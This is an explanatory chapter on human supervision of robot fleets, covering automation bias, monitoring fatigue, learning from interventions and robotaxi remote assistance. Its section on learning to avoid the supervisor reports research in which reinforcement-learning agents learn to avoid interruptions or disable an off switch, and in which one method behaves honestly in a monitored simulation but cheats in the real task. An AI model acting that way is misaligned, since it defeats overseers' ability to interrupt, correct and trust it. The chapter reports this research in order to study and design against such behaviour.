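A supervisor with only a few robots and plenty of time can still judge badly, and the automation itself may be part of the cause. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants run largely by computer.

### What automation leaves to the person

Bainbridge observes that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, often including whatever has to happen when something goes wrong. The operator still handles the hardest cases but no longer gets practice from the easy ones.

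Skills fade without that practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

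The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this, even though the process probably needs unusual actions at that moment.

Automation gives people the task of monitoring, which they do badly. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and takes in more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which is a weak check if the computer is there because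 human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A robot fleet partly changes this, because someone who supervises 100 robots can get plenty of practice even if each robot seldom needs help. But that person won't have been following a robot before it needs help, and dealing with hundreds of blocked sidewalks may prepare them poorly for their first flood.

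### Long quiet periods

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested how people cope with having almost nothing to do. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, using a version of OPS-USERS that prompted them to look at a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat three to a room, with phones, food and internet access, and knew a camera was recording them.

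The mission's required tasks took up only 1.9% of participants' time, but they were busy for 11.4% because they ordered extra searches and new plans. Even so, video showed them paying no attention to the mission for 44% of the time and full attention for 34%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

Some distracted participants still performed well. The eight best participants ignored the mission 41% of the time, barely less than the average. The winner gave it her full attention 75% of the time, but the runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate, looking back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Five people destroyed neither of the two hostile targets. More attentive people tended to do better, but the correlation was moderate (0.37) and just short of statistical significance.

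Hart also compared these scores with those from the earlier replanning experiment, whose participants were much busier. The quiet mission produced both the best and the worst results. The comparison is loose, because participants had four hours to destroy two hostile targets in the quiet mission and ten minutes to destroy five in the busy one. Video game experience was associated with better performance in the earlier experiment but with worse results at destroying targets in the quiet mission. An employer who uses the same criteria to select supervisors for busy and quiet control rooms may therefore choose the wrong people for the quiet ones.

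Hart's mission allowed for inattention, since a vehicle carried on safely while its supervisor talked about politics. The runner-up looked at his screen about once every 86 seconds. A driver who looked at the road that often at 60 km/h would travel about 1.4 kilometres between glances.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car being developed by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road. The software had detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact but had not recognized her as a pedestrian.

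The investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little to supervise its safety drivers and counter their complacency. Both criticisms of Uber fit Bainbridge's argument. Uber had given one person a job that consisted almost entirely of watching for rare failures, and relied on her to stay alert.

### Losing track and taking over

A supervisor who is busy with another task can also lose situation awareness. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews 32 studies of drivers' workload, conducted in simulators and on real roads. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload was 43.5 in manual driving, 38.6 when the car controlled its own speed, and 22.7 when it also steered. Drivers who used the spare capacity for other tasks had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Findings for cars that automate only part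 of the driving are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found workload too low or too high, while others found it similar to manual driving.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) analyzes the four-drone experiment behind Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out estimates. Mission score had a correlation of −0.89 with the time vehicles spent waiting with unnoticed problems, and −0.59 with the time they spent waiting in the queue. Part of the link results from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

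Taking over is harder still, because the supervisor has to understand the situation and then perform a task that the machine normally does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids that automated a supervisory task to different degrees in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. People performed better and had a lower workload with the aids than without them, but those who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to do the task by hand again.

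Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. A person can shut down a process manually only if it can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. The same limit applies to a robot that can't safely wait for a person's answer.

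### Approval against veto

Automation bias can affect even a supervisor who is present and informed. Cummings and Mitchell looked for it in the four-drone experiment reported in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Participants armed and fired every weapon themselves, except with the most automated aid, where the software fired unless they vetoed it. The aid that recommended schedule changes comes closest to an arrangement in which a person approves the software's proposals.

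During the missions, the 12 participants received messages, shown in red and accompanied by a sound, that certain targets were no longer to be attacked. The busy mission had three such changes and the calm one had two, so participants had at most 36 chances to attack a wrong target on the busy mission and 24 on the calm one. They attacked seven wrong targets on the busy mission (about 19% of those chances) and one on the calm mission (about 4%).

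The veto group and the group with the simplest aid both attacked more wrong targets than the groups with the two middle aids. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the veto group. Overload is a likelier explanation for the group with the simplest aid, who fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues found that they had little spare mental capacity. With only three people per aid, the differences in wrong attacks were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). If the aids made no difference, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time.

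The veto group otherwise did well. On the busy mission it scored significantly higher than the group that received recommendations, and about the same as the other two. It also had the best understanding of the current situation. So the experiment can't show whether veto lets through more mistakes than approval.

Other comparisons give approval a modest advantage. Cummings and Mitchell describe two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised up to four drones. Approval produced the best performance and situation awareness in one study, but the other found no difference between approval and veto. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which software found and identified targets for a pilot, and either the software or the pilot released the weapon. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster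 on a separate monitoring task. Having an active step may have made them more alert in general, but faster monitoring doesn't prove that they chose targets better.

The strongest reason to prefer approval for dangerous actions is still that the robot doesn't act if the supervisor is distracted or absent. Mitchell and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often ran in a mode equivalent to veto. During the Iraq war it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less harm.

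Requiring a person's approval doesn't remove automation bias, because the person can still approve without checking. A second aid may not help them check, either. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which one aid highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other and another aid was more automated. The results suggest that the highlighting could help people when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the problem, apparently because they relied on it to direct their attention. A supervisor who checks a robot's plan against a warning light should therefore know whether both depend on the same sensor.

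People can also misjudge how reliable a machine's predictions are. The aid that recommended schedule changes made predictions up to 15 minutes ahead. Those for the next five minutes were much more reliable than the later ones, but the display didn't show the difference. Participants allowed for this difference on the calm mission, but on the busy one they treated all the predictions as equally likely, which may help explain why they kept adjusting the schedule.

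### Too little trust

A supervisor who distrusts the machine makes the opposite mistake. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their work. Drone operators in Ruff and Calhoun's test had a similar problem when they took longer to choose routes with a highly automated aid.

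False alarms can make distrust reasonable. In the earlier example of a robot with rare failures, the detector raised 1,089 alarms to catch 90 of 100 failures. A supervisor who tires of the alarms and checks a random half of them would see 45 of the failures. An engineer who reports only the detector's 90% catch rate would miss that the detector and supervisor together catch only 45%.

Supervisors need a way to tell good proposals from bad ones, such as the sensor reading behind a request. Training them to trust the machine more would not solve the problem, because they might then approve the 10% of failures that the detector misses.

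### Do people do worse with more automation?

Bainbridge's argument implies a trade-off. More automation should improve results while everything works and make them worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize the main evidence for it, their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

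The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each study by degree of automation and by results, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that results improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that they worsened with every increase. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29).

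The trade-off was sharpest where systems went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that covered this step, the average correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although not all six measured both. For a robot fleet, this suggests that it is safer for software to highlight a blocked path than to also propose a way round it, provided that the supervisor has time to work out the route, which a person supervising ten robots often doesn't.

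These correlations compare only rank order, so they don't measure how much worse people did. A correlation of −0.90 means that people with more automation nearly always did worse after a failure, but possibly only slightly worse. The ranking also treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, and many of the studies were small.

Jamieson and Skraaning question both the ranking method and its relevance to complex workplaces. They tested trained operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulation, with software that guided the crew through procedures at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and on one measure it improved their situation awareness.

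Wickens and colleagues reply that in this experiment a valve in the plant failed while the software kept working. Good automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They add that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. But they concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open.

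Both sides can be right about robots. A blocked street is like the broken valve, and a capable planner should help the supervisor deal with it. If the planner misclassifies a person in the road, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment gives no reassurance about that kind of failure.

New evidence is accumulating slowly. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors* (2025) found that only about 9% of the studies it coded from a leading journal between 2020 and 2024 named replication as an aim. About three-quarters of these replications shared at least one author with the original work. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that the lumberjack effect comes from studies of trained operators in limited domains, and considers it unknown whether the effect holds for untrained users of generative AI.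 The same uncertainty applies to passers-by who help a delivery robot.

### Remedies

One remedy is adaptive automation, which leaves the person more work in quiet periods. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, notes that this is also meant to keep skills from fading.

Hart's results suggest that the extra work has to be useful. Busier participants found and destroyed targets more effectively, but for each additional percentage point of time they were busy, the share of time the vehicles kept targets in view was about 0.6 points lower. More frequent interventions interrupted the planner's tracking. Changing how often the software prompted participants did not change how busy they were overall, because they filled the quiet time with work of their own.

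Bainbridge proposes giving operators manual control briefly each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible. A fleet supervisor could easily drive one robot by hand for ten minutes a day. This would maintain steering skills, but not the ability to recognize an unusual failure. Bainbridge notes that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so she recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies.

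The software could counter automation bias by asking for the supervisor's judgement before showing its proposal. The supervisor then has to look at the scene, and any disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. But this takes longer than clicking "accept", and it is useless for decisions people can't work out, such as the best order for 50 tasks. A company could limit the effort by asking first on only a random tenth of requests.

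Another option is to let the person feel what the machine is doing, such as through a control stick that moves with its commands. Bainbridge warns that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A driver who felt the wheel pulling steadily to one side might notice such a fault early. This could help someone who supervises one vehicle with their hands on the controls, but someone who switches among ten robots on a screen has no single control stick.

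Test events address the long quiet periods. The software occasionally shows the supervisor a bad proposal that it will never carry out, and afterwards says that it was a test. Bainbridge objects to artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Tests that are clearly identified afterwards might avoid that, since they aren't the robot's real mistakes. They would also measure how many bad plans the supervisor approves, which is otherwise hard to estimate when bad plans are rare. The measurement is only useful if the tests resemble real mistakes and the supervisor can't recognize them beforehand.

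Cutting an eight-hour shift to four might do little to prevent fading attention, because most of the decline in Hart's study happened within the first three hours. Keeping to Bainbridge's half-hour limit would mean frequent handovers, and each new supervisor needs time to catch up. With a 15-minute overlap at every change, half-hour watches would take 50% more staff time, compared with 12.5% more for two-hour watches. Rotating people between watching and other work would make short watches easier to arrange but wouldn't remove the overlap.

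Most of these remedies depend on people adapting to situations that nobody specified. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, argues that variability is an asset and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. A designer who trains supervisors to respond the same way every time may lose the flexibility that justified having them.

### What a required approval guarantees

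If the software works as intended, a required approval keeps the robot from acting until a person says yes. It also records who approved the action, which matters when someone has to answer for the result. It doesn't guarantee that the person looked, understood the scene or would have recognized a mistake.

Suppose a supervisor properly examines 60% of proposals and approves the rest at a glance. When they do examine a bad plan, they detect the problem 80% of the time. The share of bad plans they approve is then

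1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52

If 20 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, about 10 still go through, each with a person's approval on record.

The supervisor may also refuse good plans. With the values from the earlier delivery example, catching the other ten or so bad plans saves about 960 units. Refusing 5% of the 980 good plans would lose 490 units, and the 1,000 requests take 2,000 units of the supervisor's time, so the company would be better off without the approvals. If a bad plan did ten times as much damage, the approvals would save about 9,600 units and be clearly worthwhile, even with this inattentive supervisor.

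Research on other kinds of AI also suggests that adding a person doesn't always improve a decision. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, and results were better for creating content. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Approving a robot's plan is a decision task, so a supervisor is likely to help most where they judge better than the optimizer, as with the robot that stood beside the stretcher in Hollywood. They are likely to help least where the optimizer is better, as with tracking in OPS-USERS.

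A company that wants to show that its approvals protect people should report how many bad proposals and how many good ones its supervisors refuse, because neither figure can be worked out from the number of actions they approve.

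## How robots learn from the supervisor's interventions

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, the log records a situation the robot handled badly and what the person did instead. Engineers can train the robot's policy on these records so that the robot needs less help with the same problem later. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action.

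### Why copying demonstrations fails

A robot trained to copy recordings of a person doing a task often goes wrong because the recordings cover only situations that the person got into. A small error takes the robot slightly off the person's path, where it has no examples to copy, so it makes a larger error and drifts further away. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

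If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the person demonstrated, it can make up to T² × ε mistakes over T steps. A robot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 that never gets back on course after its first mistake will average 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the person's actions in the situations the robot reaches:

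1. A person demonstrates the task, and the software trains a first policy to copy them.
2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included, and records the situations it reaches.
3. The person gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in a test.

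With enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the person is at most about

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the person then finishes the task. If a person can get the robot back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

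### Who starts the takeover

In DAgger, the person has to name the right action without controlling the robot. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is hard in situations a person would never have got into. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), a later variant of DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the policy learns from the periods of human control. The corrections are more natural, but someone has to watch all the time.

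ThriftyDAgger lets the robot request the takeover instead, within a budget. The engineer might allow requests in 1% of time steps, for example. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the person's data. The more their proposed actions differ, the more novel the situation.
2. A separate network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.
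3. With a 1% budget, the threshold for novelty is the value that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceed. The algorithm sets the threshold for risk the same way.
4. The robot requests a takeover when either value exceeds its threshold.
5. The robot takes control back when its own proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median.
6. After each run, the policy trains on the person's actions, and the risk network trains on everything.

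The risk test detects familiar situations that require precision, such as threading a ring over a peg. The strict rule for when the robot takes back control keeps it from asking the person for help again a moment later. Because each test has its own threshold, total requests can exceed the budget. In a simulation with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

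In that simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table shows average effort per successful training run and the success rate in 100 later tests without help.

| Method | Takeovers | Person's actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | – | – | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
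| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger's robot received more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger's, so some of its lead may come from having more data. But the version of ThriftyDAgger with only the risk test also received many human actions and did worse than HG-DAgger, which suggests that their timing matters too.

Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how long it takes a person to switch to the robot and back. Hoque and colleagues count the supervisor's burden as

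takeovers × switching time + actions

Based on the table, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the supervisor than HG-DAgger only if a switch takes more than about 38 time steps. This comparison leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching the robot, and that time is the main argument against HG-DAgger.

In a study with ten people, robots completed fewer tasks when people had to watch them than when the robots requested help. Each person supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a memory game between requests, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, people had no game and watched all three robots, which completed 5.1 tasks on average.

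After training, a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, and none with plain copying. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is too small to be strong evidence that either is better.

### Assigning people to a fleet that learns

When robots share one policy, a correction to one of them can improve all the others, so the choice of which robot to help affects how fast the fleet learns. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice by giving each robot a priority score. A free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score, stays for at least a minimum time, and leaves once another robot needs help more. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

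Their own scoring rule ranks stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those likely to get stuck. But at the beginning of training, supervisors leave stuck robots where they are, because a robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again. They spend their time giving corrections that improve the policy instead.

Hoque and colleagues compared rules by return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + H)

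where M is the number of people, N the number of robots and H the time people spend helping. In the experiments, each completed task earned 1 point, and H was in hundreds of time steps. Suppose ten people help 100 robots for 40,000 steps and the fleet completes 20,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 20,000 / 401, or about 5. But a fleet that received no help and completed only 100 tasks would have a return of 10. A company that maximized this ratio alone could end up abandoning its robots, so the total number of completed tasks matters as well.

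In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the new rule completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three environments, with up to 8.8 times their return. But the supervisors were trained programs that always gave the same answer in the same situation. In a physical test, where two people helped four robot arms push a block to a target, the new rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good pushes. The policy then looks uncertain about which one to copy, although it doesn't need help.

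The model also assumes that supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting, so a real fleet would probably gain less.

### Corrections for vision-language-action models

These early experiments trained small policies on one task at a time. Since 2025, several groups have used interventions to improve vision-language-action models, which start with broad training on many tasks. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the default is still to train such a model further on demonstrations from the robot it will control. Corrections made while the robot works address the mistakes it makes on its own. Engineers at one factory steered their robot into failures by hand and then recorded the recovery. *A Factory-Floor Deployment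 Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) warns that such staged failures may differ from the robot's own.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP from the company Physical Intelligence. It learns from demonstrations, from the robot's own attempts and from takeovers by experts. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. RECAP then rates a stretch of actions by

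advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

If the prediction drops from 100 to 80 in ten steps, the advantage is 10, which means the actions were better than expected. If it drops only to 95, the advantage is −5. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as such. When the robot is working, the policy is given the "good" label as an instruction, so it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

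*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, connects a fleet of robots to one learner. The robots upload their runs and any corrections, and an improved policy typically reaches them within seconds or tens of seconds, though they switch to it only between runs. To keep the policy from forgetting its other tasks, the learner gives each task equal weight and mixes new data with old demonstrations.

A recorded correction doesn't show which of its changes the person intended. The same problem arises when corrections are used to adjust an optimizer's weights. *OopsieRecover* (2026) adds an explanation in words and uses a vision-language model to work out which property mattered and when. If the person was straightening a mug as the robot put it down, the correction can apply to other mugs without changing how the robot moves elsewhere.

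Corrections also contain mistakes. One training method in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) keeps human corrections only from successful runs, and another always labels the person's actions as good. But a clumsy correction can precede a success, and supervisors who see the robot after a delay tend to overcorrect. *BEE* (2026) assumes less about the quality of corrections. It keeps the policy close to them where they agree and gives it more freedom to find better actions where they vary.

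The table summarizes the main results.

| Work | Tasks | Human input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Making espresso, folding laundry, assembling boxes | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for the initial model, then corrections | On some of the hardest tasks, output more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| *SOP* | Folding cloth, assembling boxes, restocking shelves | Corrections during hours of robot operation | Success often at least twice that of the same methods without the fleet system |
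| *OopsieRecover* | Three manipulation tasks | 5 to 8 explained corrections per task | 61.0% average progress on real tasks, against 35.1% for the next-best method |
| *BEE* | Three real tasks and one simulated | Corrections, with equal amounts of new data for each method | 91.2% average success, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods |

Each method's developers chose the tasks and measured the results themselves, so the rows aren't comparable. Amin and colleagues also had their robot make espresso for 13 hours, and *SOP* reports more than 36 hours of folding laundry and assembling boxes without a decline in performance. These runs show that the robots can work for long periods, but a customer would also need to know how often a person intervened.

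Simple training methods can outperform more elaborate ones. *SimPT* (2026) compared methods on seven simulated tasks. HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, succeeded 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for RECAP and 67.3% for ordinary further training. With a simpler way of collecting the corrections, RECAP fell to 66.6%, while HG-DAgger lost about two points. RECAP's weakness is probably its second network, whose predictions are unreliable when data are scarce.

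### What changes as the robot improves

Training removes the common problems first, so the remaining requests are harder. Suppose a fleet sends 90 easy requests a day that take 30 seconds each and ten hard ones that take five minutes each, for a total of 95 minutes. If the robots learn to handle 90% of the easy cases, requests fall by 81%, from 100 to 19, but the supervisor's work falls by only 43%, to about 55 minutes. A company that cut staff in proportion to requests would therefore leave its robots waiting for help. The average request also now takes nearly three minutes instead of one, and the supervisor gets less routine practice.

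The training data also depend on which mistakes the supervisor notices. Suppose obvious and subtle mistakes are equally common, but the supervisor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine in ten corrections will concern obvious mistakes. If the software treats every stretch without an intervention as good, it also learns to repeat the subtle mistakes that the supervisor missed. Letting the robot request help doesn't solve this, because the data then depend on what its detector flags. Reviewing a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened would reveal mistakes that both the supervisor and the detector missed.

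Finally, a threshold set for the old policy may not fit the new one. KnowNo's guarantee, for instance, depends on the scores the model gave to a set of past cases. After each update, engineers can rescore those cases with the new model, provided they kept the cases out of the training data. ThriftyDAgger's fixed budget causes a different problem. A much better robot still flags the most unusual 1% of situations, even if it could handle nearly all of them. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget in deployment than in training, and a lower one at night when fewer people are available.

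### Learning to avoid the supervisor

A robot that learns by trial and error to earn reward may treat an intervention as one more thing that affects its reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. In simplified terms, these interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot might also learn to disable the off switch.

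They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the total future reward of each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
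- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

where γ makes later rewards count less. If the supervisor forces the robot to stop, Sarsa uses the value of stopping and learns that the route leads to a loss. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken, so the stop doesn't count against the route. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if it uses the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

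The proof for these two methods assumes that the robot has a finite number of possible situations, can get from any of them to any other, and keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. The last condition rules out an off switch that always works, because the robot would never explore what lies beyond an interruption. The chance that pressing the switch stops the robot must start below 1 and may rise towards 1 over time. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the switch would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. An emergency stop has to be more reliable than that, so the theorem doesn't cover a street robot that has one.

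*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference depends on whether a method's objective takes the forced actions into account. Researchers had first attributed it to whether a method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. That isn't the deciding factor, because the corrected version of Sarsa also learns about its own policy.

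Researchers tested four methods on a small problem. A program could do a simulated task or a real one, which earned more. In either task, it could do the work honestly or exploit a flaw for an extra point. Before letting the program do the real task, a supervisor simulated its behaviour and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation.

- Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa tried to cheat in both tasks, and the supervisor stopped them.
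- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody stopped it from cheating.
- An evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task.

Each method behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the first outcome may be preferable despite its low reward, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

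Ignoring interventions has drawbacks too. In another test, agents using the two methods that left the off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later actions unreliable, because those methods ignored any change to the agent's actions. Similarly, a warehouse robot that ignores interruptions will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to carry it back each time.

These results don't transfer directly to vision-language-action models. A policy that only copies corrections has no reward for an intervention to reduce. RECAP does use rewards, and its second network learns from how runs ended. If a person often rescues the robot from a bad grasp, the network may rate that grasp too highly, and the robot could learn to rely on rescues. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) proposes that agents should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. An engineer could check for either behavior by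 testing whether the robot acts differently when no supervisor is available.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. In the warehouse, for example, the robot would train only on trips in dry weather.

### When a decision can pass to the robot

A designer who wants the robot to stop asking the supervisor about some kind of decision should define that kind by conditions the robot can check, such as "crossing a one-lane street at a working signal in daylight". While the supervisor is still making those decisions, the robot can record its own choice before each answer arrives.

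The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence the designer needs before letting the robot act alone. In the earlier delivery example, with a request cost of 2 and a supervisor who errs 5% of the time, the robot should act alone if fewer than about 2.6% of its plans are wrong. If it makes 113 correct choices in a row, the designer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below that limit. If it makes one mistake, the same confidence requires about 180 choices. If a mistake did 100 times as much damage, the limit would be about 0.026%, and the robot would need about 11,400 correct choices in a row. The cases also have to be varied, since 113 crossings at the same kerb provide much less evidence than 113 at different kerbs.

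Agreement with the supervisor doesn't prove that a choice was right, so someone should check a sample of choices against their outcomes. The comparison also tests the robot only in situations that the person's decisions led to, a flaw it shares with copying demonstrations. The next stage should therefore be a limited trial in which the robot acts by itself where a mistake would do little harm and a person can still correct it. Measuring the success rate separately for each part of the task, as the factory study also recommends, would show which parts still need the supervisor.

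After the transfer, the robot can still send a small random share of these decisions to the supervisor, so the designer can detect a decline in performance even if the robot's own warning signs don't show it. The designer should also set in advance the error rate at which the decision returns to the supervisor, and repeat the tests whenever the policy or the surroundings change. A fleet that updates its policy every few minutes can't repeat a long trial after each update, so the designer may need to freeze the version that makes the riskier decisions.

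## Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis combine all these parts of supervision on public streets. Most companies that run them use remote assistance, in which staff give the vehicle advice or information while it controls its own motion. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the US company Aurora states the usual rule for its driverless trucks, which is that the software follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

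Aurora was answering US Senator Edward Markey, who sent the same 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from the companies' letters and from posts by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

### One request at Waymo

The car requests remote assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly placed cones at a construction site, where the car may request help identifying which lane is closed. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car sometimes requests help as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed.

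The software passes the request to an available supervisor who is certified for that type of question. Waymo calls these supervisors agents. The agent hasn't been monitoring the car before the request. They see live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what it has detected, and they can rewind the video.

Some questions need only a yes or no. For harder ones, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street had to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars normally stay out of private driveways, but an agent's guidance let this one use a driveway.

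The car remains in control while it waits for the agent's answer, which takes seconds on average. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The software checks any advice it receives against what is happening around the car. In another of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road after the agent proposed it.

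The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car. If advice doesn't get a stopped car moving, Waymo can send roadside staff to fetch it. Taking requests from a pool spares agents the long periods of watching that people handle badly, but they have to understand each scene from scratch.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they help only when the car or a passenger requests it. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they may drive it themselves, but they can take over only when it is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then limits them to 10 miles per hour.

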